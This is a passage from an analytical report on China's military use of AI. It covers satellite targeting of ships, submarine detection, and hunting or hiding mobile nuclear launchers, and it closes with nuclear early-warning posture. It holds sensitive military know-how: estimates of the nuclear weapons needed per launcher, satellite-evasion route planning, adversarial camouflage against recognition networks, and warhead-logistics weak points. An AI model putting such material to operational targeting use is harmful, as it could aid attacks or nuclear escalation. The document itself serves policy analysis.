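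The third case is a set of radar images of Naval Station Norfolk in Virginia, the world's largest naval base, taken in 2024 by the commercial satellite Taijing-4 03. They show three carriers, what look like two destroyers, and four vessels that analysts could not identify. The EurAsian Times' *China Scans ‘World’s Largest Naval Base’ In USA* traces the images to publicity by the satellite's maker, and cites the Global Times for the claim that the satellite carries AI processors. The images show that the radar works, but they include no recognition score, and ships tied up at a famous base are about the easiest naval targets to recognize. Ships at sea are harder because they move, which blurs radar images, and can use reflectors that make a small decoy look large.

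A team at the Dalian Naval Academy tried to identify American warships from their wakes in free, low-resolution images where the ship was smaller than a pixel. Asia Times reports that the method has trouble with strong wind, high waves and fast ships, and that the team wanted more tests on real data. The method therefore belongs at the simulated level.

The other project is a radar satellite in geosynchronous orbit, where it stays over the same region as the Earth rotates. Chen describes in *3 satellites to track all?* how it followed the Towa Maru, a 340-metre oil tanker, in the South China Sea from 35,800 kilometres up. The images are undated, and the tanker was about as large as a carrier and had no reason to hide. Chen suggests that three such satellites could watch important targets all over the world. Three could cover most of the globe, but each radar can examine only part of its field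 of view at once. The echoes are also very weak, because their strength falls with the fourth power of distance. The same radar would receive an echo about 26 million times weaker than from 500 kilometres. A large antenna and long exposures partly compensate for this, but long exposures blur moving ships.

Newer work tries to automate more of the analyst's job. Chinese aerospace researchers presented the Air Target Agent System in April 2026, according to The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026). It uses several cooperating language models and is meant to do more than recognise objects in satellite images. In *Airport Aircraft Target Tracking Method Based on Joint Surveillance* (2024), Chen, Liu and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institute, used Jilin-1 images to study how several satellites could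 track aircraft at an airfield.

The best evidence of practical use comes from MizarVision, a private company founded in Hangzhou in 2021. It combines Western and Chinese data and uses AI to catalogue American ships, aircraft and missile defences. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that images attributed to the company showed the American build-up in the Middle East before the attack on Iran in 2026, including the movements of two carriers. MizarVision is not part of the PLA, but it holds a certificate that the PLA requires of its suppliers. Its success is better evidence of what such a company can do in peacetime than in a war with China, when Western companies could stop selling the images.

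### Satellites that approach other satellites

AI also helps with watching and approaching objects in orbit. A satellite's path is predictable, so software can compare its expected position with the observed one and flag a manoeuvre. Even a small change in altitude soon becomes visible, because a satellite one kilometre higher than another falls behind it by about nine kilometres on every orbit. Approaching a target safely also requires working out from images which way it is facing and whether it is spinning, which a trained recognition program is well suited to do.

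Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for software to detect unusual orbits, estimate a satellite's orientation, predict what equipment it carries and let satellites in low orbit observe those above them. Some notices were so short that "algorithm" might mean ordinary orbital calculations. The Chinese word for "target" can also simply mean an object to observe.

China has practised manoeuvring satellites close to one another. In March 2025 General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force said that five Chinese satellites had made controlled movements in and around one another, and compared this to dogfighting. Later that year two Chinese satellites, Shijian-21 and Shijian-25, came together in geosynchronous orbit in what looked to outside observers like a refuelling test. Such manoeuvres have peaceful uses, such as repair and refuelling, which an executive at a Beijing company told the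 Chinese Academy of Engineering he hoped to offer. But a satellite that can dock with a partner can also inspect, jam or push an enemy's satellite. Neither event shows that AI steered the satellites, since conventional guidance software can also do this.

American commanders worry about attacks on satellites that carry nuclear orders. Admiral Rich Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that Chinese space weapons focused on American nuclear command and control (The Washington Times, 2026). He named missiles that destroy satellites and equipment that jams encrypted links. In its purchase requests, the PLA asks for AI tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications, but does not specify nuclear communications.

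### Could AI expose submarines?

Radar and light penetrate only a short way into seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. If sound spreads out evenly in all directions, the distance at which a listener can detect a submarine is roughly

R = k√(P/N)

where P is the power of the submarine's noise, N is the background noise and k depends on the sonar and its software. A submarine a hundred times louder than another, as the first Type 094s were by one estimate compared with the best foreign boats, can therefore be heard ten times as far away.

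AI can raise k by picking out a faint, repeating pattern that an operator would miss. If a new program can recognise a signal four times weaker than before, the detection range doubles, say from 10 to 20 kilometres, and each sensor covers four times the area. A navy would then need about 4,000 sensors instead of 16,000 to cover five million square kilometres, roughly the size of the Philippine Sea. It would still have to build, power and connect those thousands of sensors, and protect them from an enemy who can cut the network's cables.

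Layers of warmer and colder water bend sound and create zones where a submarine is hard to hear. The PLA has asked for programs to predict these layers, salinity and background noise. It has also asked for programs to sharpen faint sonar signals, help torpedoes home in on their targets and build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. Probasco and colleagues connect the large number of these requests with China's concern about American submarines. Forecasts of ocean conditions also help fishing, research and navigation.

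Methods that don't rely on sound have their own limits. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but doubling the distance cuts the disturbance to one-eighth. One PLA request described a "global underwater marine environment dynamic analysis system" that would use satellite measurements of the sea's height and temperature to help predict how sound travels. Finding a submarine directly from these measurements is much harder, because a slow boat at depth changes the surface far less than ordinary waves do. AI cannot recover a signal that the sensor never recorded, and China has few recordings of American missile submarines on patrol to train a program on.

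Some American analysts nevertheless take the threat seriously. In a 2024 report for the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, cited by Saalman, Christenson warned that AI, quantum computing, better sensors and autonomous vehicles could endanger missile submarines, and suggested mobile land-based missiles as a possible supplement. Such a supplement may be prudent, but a disarming attack would require much more than detecting an occasional submarine. Suppose ten American missile submarines are at sea and China has a 90 per cent chance of locating each one at a given moment. If the chances are independent, China can locate all ten only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and a single submarine that escapes can carry 20 missiles.

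Sensors are more useful in small areas, and the areas that matter most to China are close to home. In 2016 a Chinese company proposed a network of detectors that became known as the "Underwater Great Wall", and Saalman describes suggestions that unmanned submarines could work with it at narrow straits. Such a network could warn of American attack submarines entering the protected waters where China would probably keep its own missile submarines. AI would then help protect China's second-strike capability. Peck (2025) reports in *China's military wants to target US undersea sensor network* that Chinese experts see several vulnerabilities in the American undersea network. If China disabled that network in a crisis, Chinese submarines would be harder to track, but Washington might read the attack as preparation for a more serious one.

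### The kill web and its weak points

In a traditional kill chain, one sensor reports to one command post, which gives orders to one weapon unit. A kill web connects many of each. Three sensors, two command posts and four missile units provide 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible routes from detection to attack, and 16 remain if the enemy destroys one sensor.

The extra routes make an attack much more likely to succeed. Suppose an attack requires five steps, from detection to the final update, and each works 90 per cent of the time. The whole attack then works 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the time. If every step has an independent and equally good backup, each step works 99 per cent of the time and the whole attack 95 per cent. AI's role is to manage the large volume of data that results. Trevithick lists its tasks as flagging points of interest, identifying targets, proposing the best weapon and sending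 information where it is needed.

The PLA has built some of the parts, including imaging satellites and long-range missiles. Correll testified that its air force has almost doubled its fleet of surveillance and electronic warfare aircraft in two decades. A full-size model of an American carrier stands on a range in the Taklamakan Desert. The purchase requests show that the PLA wants to connect its satellites, aircraft and missiles, in some cases by combining drone cameras and heat sensors with military, civilian and even foreign-owned satellites.

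Senator Rounds said in December 2026 that China was adding AI to its network faster than expected. He also warned that war "could happen a lot more quickly" because of AI in such networks. His mention of quantum computing is the least convincing part of his remark, since quantum computers have no demonstrated use in finding ships. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) had given a less alarming picture in April, although one analyst in Taiwan thought China might already lead in AI for drone swarms. Both accounts can be right if China is behind overall but catching up quickly in this area.

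The network's main weakness is that its backups can fail together. Ten satellites that use the same recognition program can all mistake the same decoy for a carrier, and their matching reports will make the identification look more certain. Jamming can cut many links at once, and a false position entered at one command post can spread to every missile unit. A fleet can also calculate when satellites will pass over, then change course, stop transmitting or release decoys at the right moment. The attacker then has to wait for a better track or fire on an old one, and a faster network leaves less time to notice that the track is wrong.

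## Can AI find mobile nuclear missiles, and can it help hide them?

Mobile missile launchers are harder to find than aircraft carriers because they are much smaller and land offers more places to hide than the open sea. Chinese researchers fear that American AI will find China's launchers anyway, and one Rocket Force researcher has spoken of using AI to conceal them. AI makes the search faster and cheaper, but no public evidence shows that it can track a whole force of dispersed launchers closely enough for an attacker to destroy them all.

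### How launchers survive

In peacetime, Chinese crews keep their launchers and missiles together in garrisons and leave mainly for training. A garrison cannot move, so a surprise attack could destroy every launcher inside. Glaser and Fetter (2016) studied whether the United States could destroy China's nuclear forces. They write that in a crisis the Rocket Force would first have to bring warheads out of storage by road or rail, with armed escorts and special rail cars, and mount them on missiles at the garrisons or at a meeting point in the field. An attacker who recognised these movements could strike the storage sites, or the bridges and tunnels on the way, before the launchers were ready.

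China's central warhead store is an obvious weak point. It lies at Hongchuan in the Qinling Mountains, and a single narrow road leads in and out, according to a US Air Force institute's study that The Washington Times (2026) reported in March. The number of missile brigades grew by about 35 per cent between 2016 and 2021, but the units that support nuclear warheads did not grow to match. AI could be very useful to an attacker here, because watching a few known roads and railway lines is easier than searching all of China.

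Once the launchers had left, their crews would move at night or between satellite passes, wait in tunnels, then drive to a firing point, raise the missile and launch. Analysts have found many prepared firing points in commercial satellite images, because each has a loop where the long vehicles can turn round. An attacker could destroy those points in advance, so the launchers' survival depends on firing from unprepared sites.

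State television showed crews practising this kind of movement in June 2026. Launchers crossed rough ground in the Gobi Desert, and the broadcaster described a shift from fixed launch sites to less predictable ones, according to Global Times' *Chinese official media showcases DF-17 hypersonic missile launch for first time* (2026). Movement in the field therefore counts as "in service", although state media is the only source. The account mentions more automation but not AI.

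The best-known hunt for mobile missiles, in the 1991 Gulf War, failed. American aircraft controlled the skies over Iraq and flew about 1,000 sorties against some 30 Scud launchers in six weeks, with no confirmed kills. Iraq fired 88 missiles. Its crews shortened their launch preparations, stayed off the radio and set out decoy vehicles.

Glaser and Fetter warn against assuming that China would do equally well. China is far larger than Iraq and has much better air defences, but its DF-31A intercontinental missile weighs ten times as much as a Scud. The DF-31A's launcher was the largest vehicle on Chinese roads when they wrote, and it travels with a convoy of support vehicles. American intelligence had not looked for Iraqi hiding places before the war, but it has probably spent years studying China's.

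### How many weapons would an attack need?

A launcher that drives at speed v for time t in an unknown direction could be anywhere in a circle with the area

A = π(vt)²

At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher can travel 20 kilometres in 30 minutes, so the circle covers about 1,260 square kilometres. In three minutes it can travel two kilometres, and the circle covers about 13. Suppose one nuclear weapon destroys any launcher within three kilometres, an area of about 28 square kilometres. The attacker then needs about 45 weapons in the first case and one in the second. (Circles cannot cover an area without overlapping, so the first figure would really be at least 54.)

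These figures assume the launcher starts moving at once and can drive anywhere. The table changes those assumptions but keeps the same speed and weapon.

| Situation | Where the launcher could be | Weapons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen for 3 minutes, free to drive anywhere | About 13 square km | 1 |
| Unseen for 30 minutes, free to drive anywhere | About 1,260 square km | 45 |
| Unseen for 30 minutes on one road, direction known | 20 km of road | 4 |
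| Unseen for 30 minutes on one road, direction unknown | 40 km of road | 7 |
| Unseen for 30 minutes, free to drive anywhere, with four perfect decoys | Five areas of 1,260 square km | 225 |
| Unseen for two hours under cloud, free to drive anywhere | About 20,100 square km | 718 |

A launcher can keep moving from its last sighting until the weapon explodes, so the attacker must cover the whole area it could have reached. Suppose a satellite picture is five minutes old when it arrives, analysts take ten minutes to find the launcher in it, leaders take 15 to decide, and the missile flies for 25. The launcher has had 55 minutes to drive away, and the attacker needs about 151 weapons. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, the number falls to about 106. Even if everything before launch took no time, the launcher could still move during the missile's flight, and the attacker would need 31 weapons.

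The attacker could avoid this problem by correcting the missile's aim in flight, but American nuclear missiles cannot do that. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) explain in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that the United States has not let them receive new information after launch because an enemy might interfere with the signal. A ballistic missile's warheads also cannot manoeuvre after release, about ten minutes into the flight. The three-minute case would therefore require a new kind of missile, or an aircraft or drone already close to the launcher. A drone with a conventional warhead would have to be more precise. If the warhead destroys a launcher within 50 metres, it covers less than a hundredth of a square kilometre, so the drone must keep the launcher in view until it hits.

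Mobile launchers are much easier to destroy if they have to stay on roads. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker would need from several to a dozen nuclear weapons for each launcher on a single road, and at least several dozen if the launcher could choose among many roads or leave them. Attacking 100 launchers would take 700 weapons at seven each, or 4,500 at 45 each. The United States has about 1,800 deployed warheads, and CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* assumes that the country would have to hold back half of them to deter Russia. The remaining 900 would be enough for the 700-weapon attack, with only 200 left for China's roughly 320 silos, but 4,500 is more than the entire deployed force. China therefore gains a lot if its launchers can cross open country, as the Gobi film suggests they can.

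Once a launcher reaches a tunnel, it no longer needs to keep moving. If ten tunnels are within reach and each has two entrances, the attacker has 20 points to hit, whether the launcher has been out of sight for half an hour or three days. Attacking all the entrances works only if the attacker knows about every tunnel. Blocking them could trap the launcher without destroying it, and CSIS notes that the United States has shown it can hit deeply buried sites with conventional weapons.

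### Can satellites and AI keep a launcher in view?

Because of darkness and cloud, optical satellites can see land only about 30 per cent of the time on average. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases. All four were visible at once for less than 1 per cent of the year. An attacker trying to see every Chinese launcher area at once would have the same difficulty, so it would need radar.

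Besides taking pictures, a radar satellite can pick out moving vehicles, because an echo from a moving object returns at a slightly different frequency. Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has detected cars moving as slowly as 8 kilometres an hour. When a launcher stops, this frequency difference disappears, and the satellite has to find it again in an ordinary radar picture. Mountains can also block the radar's view.

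The cost of radar satellites used to be enough to rule out tracking mobile missiles from space. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a fleet of 21 would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. The fleet could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time, and raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites. *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated attacks on mobile launchers and found that tracking them would take 50 or more radar satellites and a few hundred billion dollars.

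Small commercial satellites have weakened that argument. By 2024 the Finnish company ICEYE was building radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each covered about a hundredth as much ground as one of the 2007 designs, so 2,100 of them would match the fleet of 21 for roughly $10 billion to $21 billion. That comparison counts only the area covered, and small radars may be worse at detecting slow vehicles. But a rich country could now plausibly afford constant radar coverage, so China can't rely on the price to protect its launchers. MacDonald also found that cheap countermeasures, some of which China already has, would defeat the satellites, and that finding has held up better.

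More satellites also mean more pictures for software to search, and false alarms would be an even bigger problem than with warships. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a program that mistakes one in every 10,000 other vehicles for a launcher could produce about 100 false targets for every real one.

Following a launcher is harder than finding it once. Suppose the satellites take a new picture every three minutes, and the program picks out the right vehicle 99 per cent of the time. That makes 480 pictures a day, so the chance of never confusing the launcher with another vehicle that day is 0.99⁴⁸⁰, or less than 1 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of following it all day, the program could make only about one mistake in 4,500 pictures. A lost launcher might turn up again in a later picture, but an attack on the whole force requires accurate positions for all the launchers at the same moment.

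A program's estimate of its own accuracy can also be wrong. The US Air Force trained a program to recognise a missile from pictures taken at a slant, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was correct about 25 per cent of the time, but its own estimate was 90 per cent. A commander who trusted that estimate and destroyed every target the program identified correctly would expect ten out of 100 launchers to survive, but 75 would.

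The case that AI can find mobile missiles is stronger if it draws on other sources as well as satellites. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a 2020 American report from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, argues that AI could combine drone video, intercepted messages, tracked phones, hacked security cameras and spies' reports, since no single sensor will solve the problem. These sources could reveal a launcher that no satellite can see. If a guard's phone connects to a mast near a tunnel every time a launcher arrives, a program can learn the pattern and predict the launcher's next stop. Glaser and Fetter cite research showing that the United States had some success locating Soviet mobile missiles from their radio signals during the Cold War.

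The United States is certainly interested in using AI to find mobile missiles. Fetter and Sankaran describe Project Maven, which used AI to find targets in drone footage from Iraq and Syria, and a Pentagon research programme to spot preparations for missile launches, especially in North Korea. North Korea is much smaller than China, so success there would not transfer directly to China. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) argues that scholars generally underestimate the difficulty because they assume the crews will operate their launchers badly. This criticism seems right for the best crews. But the Foreign Policy Research Institute's methods rely on carelessness, and a force that has to move hundreds of vehicles and thousands of soldiers at once will make some mistakes.

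### What Chinese researchers fear

On 23 November 2026 the New York Times reported on more than 100 recent Chinese studies of AI and nuclear weapons. Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent, had reviewed the studies and interviewed experts and former American officials. According to *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), the studies warned that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster.

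Several of the experts agreed that Beijing takes the danger seriously. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, said Chinese leaders think AI is making it much harder for their missiles to survive. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wrote that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing. Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, said the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry.

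The review documents these fears but does not show that AI can find the missiles, as Noude (2026) notes in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*. Noude adds that the newspaper's account contains no official statement from Beijing. The number of studies is also a poor measure of how many commanders share the fear, since researchers who write about a threat usually take it seriously. Chinese authors have overestimated American military AI before, as CSET found in 2020.

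The fear itself is well established, though. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* cites a 2019 Chinese article on the growing American ability to detect and hit missiles, and a 2025 publication from a Shanghai institute predicting that China would respond by making its nuclear forces more mobile. China could also respond by adding launchers and warheads, and Zhang sees the whole build-up partly as such a response.

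The review includes a claim by two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences that if the United States built AI into its nuclear decision-making, it could cut the process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". Neither account of the review mentions a test or an American plan behind the claim.

Faster decisions would help in a hunt for launchers, but less than the figure suggests. In the earlier example, where AI already does the analysis, cutting decision time from 15 minutes to 90 seconds reduces the number of weapons needed for one launcher from about 106 to about 53. The missile still takes 25 minutes to arrive. An American president who had already decided to attack could also save the decision time without AI, by authorising the strike in advance.

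Even if a program produces options in 90 seconds, a president does not have to choose one that quickly. Philip Reiner, of the Institute for Security and Technology in California, told the newspaper that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to fire. A program's confidence in a mobile launcher's position could therefore influence the decision to attack, and the Air Force test shows how wrong that confidence can be.

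### The Israeli example

Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 gave Chinese planners a more concrete reason to worry. Israel said it had destroyed 120 mobile launchers, a third of Iran's force, and prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran's first two waves contained 150 missiles, and later waves contained only tens. CSIS treats the attack as a better guide than the Scud hunt because Israel had spent years preparing, infiltrating the Iranian military and smuggling attack drones into the country.

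Even by Israel's count, however, two-thirds of the launchers survived. Israel could accept that because the missiles were conventional and it had defences against them, but the same result would be a disaster for a country attacking a nuclear force. CSIS attributes the success to intelligence, covert operations and precision weapons, and does not isolate any contribution from AI. China is also much larger than Iran, and CSIS doubts that the United States could control the air over it. Without that control, aircraft or drones could not wait above a launcher's hiding place.

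CSIS also used the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang's model to estimate how many Chinese launchers would survive an American nuclear attack. Few would survive a surprise attack in peacetime. In the 2030s, even a larger force on high alert might have no more than 22 launchers left, with fewer than 30 working warheads. This estimate assumes that American sensors keep improving and that some Chinese warheads fail.

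Results like these depend heavily on the probability of finding a launcher, which nobody outside the two governments knows. If China had 150 launchers in the field, about 22 would survive an attack that found and destroyed 85 per cent of them, and 75 would survive one that destroyed half. AI might raise the percentage destroyed and good hiding might lower it, so the model shows how much that percentage matters but does not show whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage. Even fewer than 30 warheads of 425 kilotons each would devastate American cities. CSIS concludes that it would be dangerous for the United States to try to exploit China's weakness.

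Wu's own work gives some reason to think that China can live with a good deal of risk. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu modelled a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" in all of them. In *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), Wu had argued that China relies on "first strike uncertainty", meaning that an attacker can't be confident of destroying all its nuclear weapons. On this view, better American AI would undermine China's deterrent only if it convinced a president that none, or almost none, of the launchers had escaped. Chinese leaders may not find that reassuring, because their country's safety would depend on an American president's caution.

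### Using AI to hide launchers

The same techniques that help a hunter can help a crew plan its movements. A computer can work out from the satellites' orbits when each stretch of road will be in view. A route-planning program divides the map into road sections and looks for the route with the lowest total cost, which might be

travel time + k × time in view

where k is the number of minutes of delay that the planner will accept to avoid one minute in view. Suppose one route takes 40 minutes with ten in view, and another takes 55 minutes with two in view. If k is 1, the costs are 50 and 57, so the program picks the faster route. If k is 3, they are 70 and 61, and it picks the better hidden one.

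Ordinary software can solve this problem for one launcher. AI becomes more useful when many launchers share roads and tunnels, a bridge is down or a satellite changes its orbit. Reinforcement learning could train a program to disperse launchers in a simulator, rewarding it for each one that escapes a simulated search. The program would have to keep the launchers far enough apart that one weapon could not destroy two, but within reach of fuel, guards and firing points.

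An enemy with the same map and a similar program may be able to predict the launcher's best route. A good planner would therefore choose at random among several nearly equal routes. If the launcher could be in any of ten equally good hiding places, the attacker would have to watch or hit all ten.

This method works less well as the number of satellites grows. Fetter and Sankaran report that the American company Planet planned to photograph places up to 30 times a day, compared with an average of six in 2024. Thirty evenly spaced pictures a day would give a launcher 48 minutes between them, long enough to drive 32 kilometres. Several satellite fleets together could close most of the gaps, especially if they included radar. The program could then only look for cloud, tunnels or steep valleys.

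AI can also test camouflage. Engineers can train their own recognition program on satellite pictures of launchers, then change the paint, netting or outline until the program no longer recognises the vehicle. Inputs designed to fool one neural network often fool others built by different teams, so Chinese engineers might not need a copy of the American software. But a pattern that works against a camera may do nothing against radar, and the Rocket Force could not be sure that it worked against secret American software until a war.

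Decoys can overwhelm tracking software by giving it too many apparent launchers to follow. A convincing decoy has to copy the real vehicle's heat, radar echo and movements as well as its shape. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on disguising a real intercontinental missile as an ordinary articulated lorry, which satellites could not have told apart from hundreds of thousands of others. China would find it hard to disguise its largest missiles this way. False radio traffic is cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran think generative AI could produce convincing fake transmissions, and that a country could deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one. A 2021 PLA Daily article warned that an enemy could lead an AI model to a false conclusion by revealing or hiding information.

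These uses are possible, but there is little evidence that China is applying AI to its launchers. The clearest statement came in October 2022 from Yang Biwu, a Rocket Force researcher who had worked on the launch vehicle for the DF-17, a medium-range missile that carries a hypersonic glide vehicle. Chan reports in *China is working on ‘invisible’ missile launchers for ‘future combat’* that Yang told state television AI would make launchers more tactical and "invisible", and that in future wars "our counterparts will not see us". The claim belongs at the "written about" level because Yang gave no test result and "invisible" could mean many things, including better paint or route-planning software.

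The connection with nuclear weapons is also loose. The DF-17 was designed mainly for a war over Taiwan, although the broadcast showed camouflaged launchers for the DF-41, an intercontinental nuclear missile, according to EurAsian Times' *China Developing ‘Invisible Launchers’ For Its Dongfeng Missiles*. Song Zhongping, a former PLA instructor, linked camouflage with China's policy of no first use. That explains why the Rocket Force would want such launchers, but it is not evidence that they exist.

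Yang promises more than the research could deliver, even if it succeeds. A vehicle large enough to carry an intercontinental missile gives off heat, needs strong roads or firm ground, and travels with other vehicles. AI could make it harder to identify or its movements harder to predict, a more modest aim that may be enough. Glaser and Fetter judged in 2016 that China had excellent odds of keeping its launchers safe over the long term if it dispersed them early, fired from unprepared sites and followed good practice in the field. Cheap radar satellites and better AI have since made launchers easier to find, but a launcher can still move while an incoming missile is in flight.

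Early dispersal is the hardest of those conditions to meet, because it is a political decision. Launchers are easy to destroy in their garrisons, but sending them out armed with nuclear weapons would signal to the United States that China expected an attack. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles.

After dispersing, launcher crews would need to stay in touch with headquarters. A crew can receive orders without transmitting, but headquarters then cannot tell whether the launcher has broken down, reached its tunnel or been destroyed. Short radio bursts and buried telephone lines reduce the risk of discovery, though crews can use buried lines only where China has already laid them. A planning program at headquarters would have less information about the launchers' locations the better the crews hid.

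## What does AI do in China's nuclear early warning?

China cannot hide its roughly 320 missile silos as it can its mobile launchers, but it could still save the missiles inside by firing them before an attacker's warheads landed. To do so, it would have to recognise the attack within minutes, and Chinese researchers think AI could help. China already has warning satellites and radars in service, but the evidence that AI interprets their data comes almost entirely from journal articles.

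### Firing before the enemy's missiles land

The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, describes the PLA's "early warning counterstrike" as a rapid nuclear counterattack that would begin once China was certain an enemy had launched nuclear missiles, but before any of them exploded. Cheng, who quotes the passage, notes that the Pentagon equates the term with launch on warning, a policy similar to one the United States has long maintained.

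For most of its nuclear history, China planned to retaliate only after an attack had landed, and its doctrine held that a country able to do this did not need early warning. Because China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, retaliation would have taken hours or possibly days, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Waiting for a nuclear explosion lets leaders be certain that the attack is real and not a computer error, but the country loses missiles in the attack. If an attack would destroy 90 of 100 loaded silos, waiting would leave only ten missiles to fire back, instead of the 100 available if the country launched in time. An attacker who expects the silos to be empty when its warheads arrive also has less reason to attack them.

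Researchers at the Rocket Force University of Engineering make a similar case in articles published between 2016 and 2020. They call early warning counterstrike a "new form" of active defence that would let China respond without first absorbing a nuclear explosion. Much of their work is about how to score such a system, for example by estimating how much each piece of equipment contributes to the result.

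### From detection to launch

An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust of a climbing rocket and alerts a command centre on the ground. Large radars later pick up the missile or its warheads in space, confirm that something is coming and measure its path. Staff at the command centre judge whether the warning is real, leaders decide whether to retaliate, and missile crews fire if ordered.

The Department of War's 2025 report to Congress gives times for the first steps in this sequence. In the passages Erickson quotes, Chinese satellites can "reportedly" detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of its launch, and an alert goes to a command centre within three to four minutes. The word "reportedly" suggests that the department is repeating a claim it has not confirmed. It is also unclear whether the three to four minutes are counted from the launch or from the detection.

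A Chinese satellite needs 90 seconds to detect a rocket. This figure is unrelated to the claim by two Chinese researchers that AI could cut American nuclear decision-making to 90 seconds.

| Step | Who or what does it | Published time | What outsiders can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the launch | Infrared satellites | Within 90 seconds | In service, according to the Department of War |
| Alert a command centre | Satellite links | Three to four minutes | In service, according to the Department of War |
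| Confirm and track | Large radars | None | In service, according to the Department of War; displayed on film |
| Judge the warning | Command centre staff | None | Procedure unknown |
| Decide | China's top leaders | None | Procedure unknown |
| Fire | Missile crews | None | Practised in December 2024, according to the Department of War |

Erickson quotes no times for the later steps. The department may still have estimates, because Korda (2026) explains in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that its annual report now focuses on new information and no longer repeats older assessments.

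A rough calculation with invented values shows how little time the later steps might have. Suppose an American missile takes 30 minutes to fly 10,000 kilometres, and Chinese crews need five minutes to receive an order and fire. If the satellite alert arrives four minutes after launch, leaders have 21 minutes to judge and decide. But a radar near the target with a range of 4,000 kilometres will not detect the warhead until minute 18. Leaders who wait for the radar to confirm the attack have seven minutes left, a third of the time they had after the satellite alert.

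A radar placed further forward would detect the warhead sooner. But a missile from a submarine in the western Pacific might arrive in 15 minutes, leaving six minutes after the satellite alert. Cheng cites an estimate by Kristensen that Chinese leaders would have only a couple of minutes to deliberate. This makes any software that saves a minute attractive, but it also makes it tempting to shorten or skip confirmation of the alert.

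### What is in service

China has published very little about its warning satellites, which it describes as tests of communications technology. Outside analysts think they carry infrared sensors. Each satellite can monitor continuously from geosynchronous orbit. Cheng lists three satellites: TJS-2, TJS-5 and TJS-6. The Department of War reports that China launched two more in 2024 and early 2025, which would make five if all still work.

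The radars are large phased arrays, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. Cheng lists five sites: Korla in the far west, Pingliang in Gansu, Huanan in the north-east, and Linan and Yiyuan nearer the east coast. Chinese state media showed one of these radars in a Lunar New Year video for Xi. According to EurAsian Times' *China Flashes "Anti-Hypersonic" Gigantic Radar*, it can reportedly detect hypersonic missiles thousands of miles away, but the video cannot confirm that range.

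The missiles are closer to readiness than they used to be. The Department of War believes that more than 100 of the silos hold DF-31-type missiles, which it says are "very likely intended to support" early warning counterstrike. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) quotes the same judgement. In December 2024 the PLA also launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which a force that planned to fire before incoming missiles land would need to practise.

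Another launch that year is harder to interpret. In September 2024 the Rocket Force fired an intercontinental missile about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such open-ocean test since 1980. Decker Eveleth, an analyst whom Cheng cites, suggested that it might have simulated an early warning counterstrike. The Department of War thinks the PLA was probably practising a launch meant to intimidate an enemy in a crisis. Firing a single missile on a planned date would be better practice for that than for a rapid response to warning.

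The main uncertainty is whether China's missiles normally have their warheads mounted. A silo missile can be used in a nuclear counterstrike within minutes only if its warhead is already in place, and Kristensen and colleagues doubt that Xi would normally give warheads to the troops. The Rocket Force does keep some units at higher readiness and runs drills it calls "combat readiness duty" and "high alert duty". These drills show that it wants to move quickly from peace to war, but not that its missiles are armed.

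Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China has everything it needs for a "rudimentary" launch-on-warning posture: warning sensors, missiles that crews can launch at short notice, and a command system that can process warnings and send orders. They found in November 2025 that the PLA did not appear to have adopted the posture yet. Cheng wrote a month later that China was probably in the process of adopting it. Both judgements can be true, because a country can build and rehearse a capability before its leaders agree to rely on it. The sensors are in service, but China has not been confirmed to have adopted early warning counterstrike as a standing policy.

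China has not acknowledged such a policy. Its 2015 defence white paper and November 2025 arms control white paper both mention strategic early warning and rapid response as aims, and the 2025 paper repeats China's no-first-use pledge.

### Does it break the promise of no first use?

Chinese officials and military writers disagree about whether launch on warning would violate China's no first use policy. The 2013 textbook maintains that launching before the enemy's warheads explode is consistent with the policy. The Rocket Force University articles seem to assume the same, since they define an early warning counterstrike as a response to an enemy's first strike. But Fu Cong, then the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, called on all nuclear states to give up launch on warning, which he said would violate no first use.

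The textbook has the better argument if the warning is correct, because the enemy has already used its weapons. But a false warning would lead China to fire the first nuclear missiles of the war, whatever its leaders believed. A country that waits for a nuclear explosion can't make this mistake, whereas under early warning counterstrike, China's no-first-use pledge is only as reliable as its warning system.

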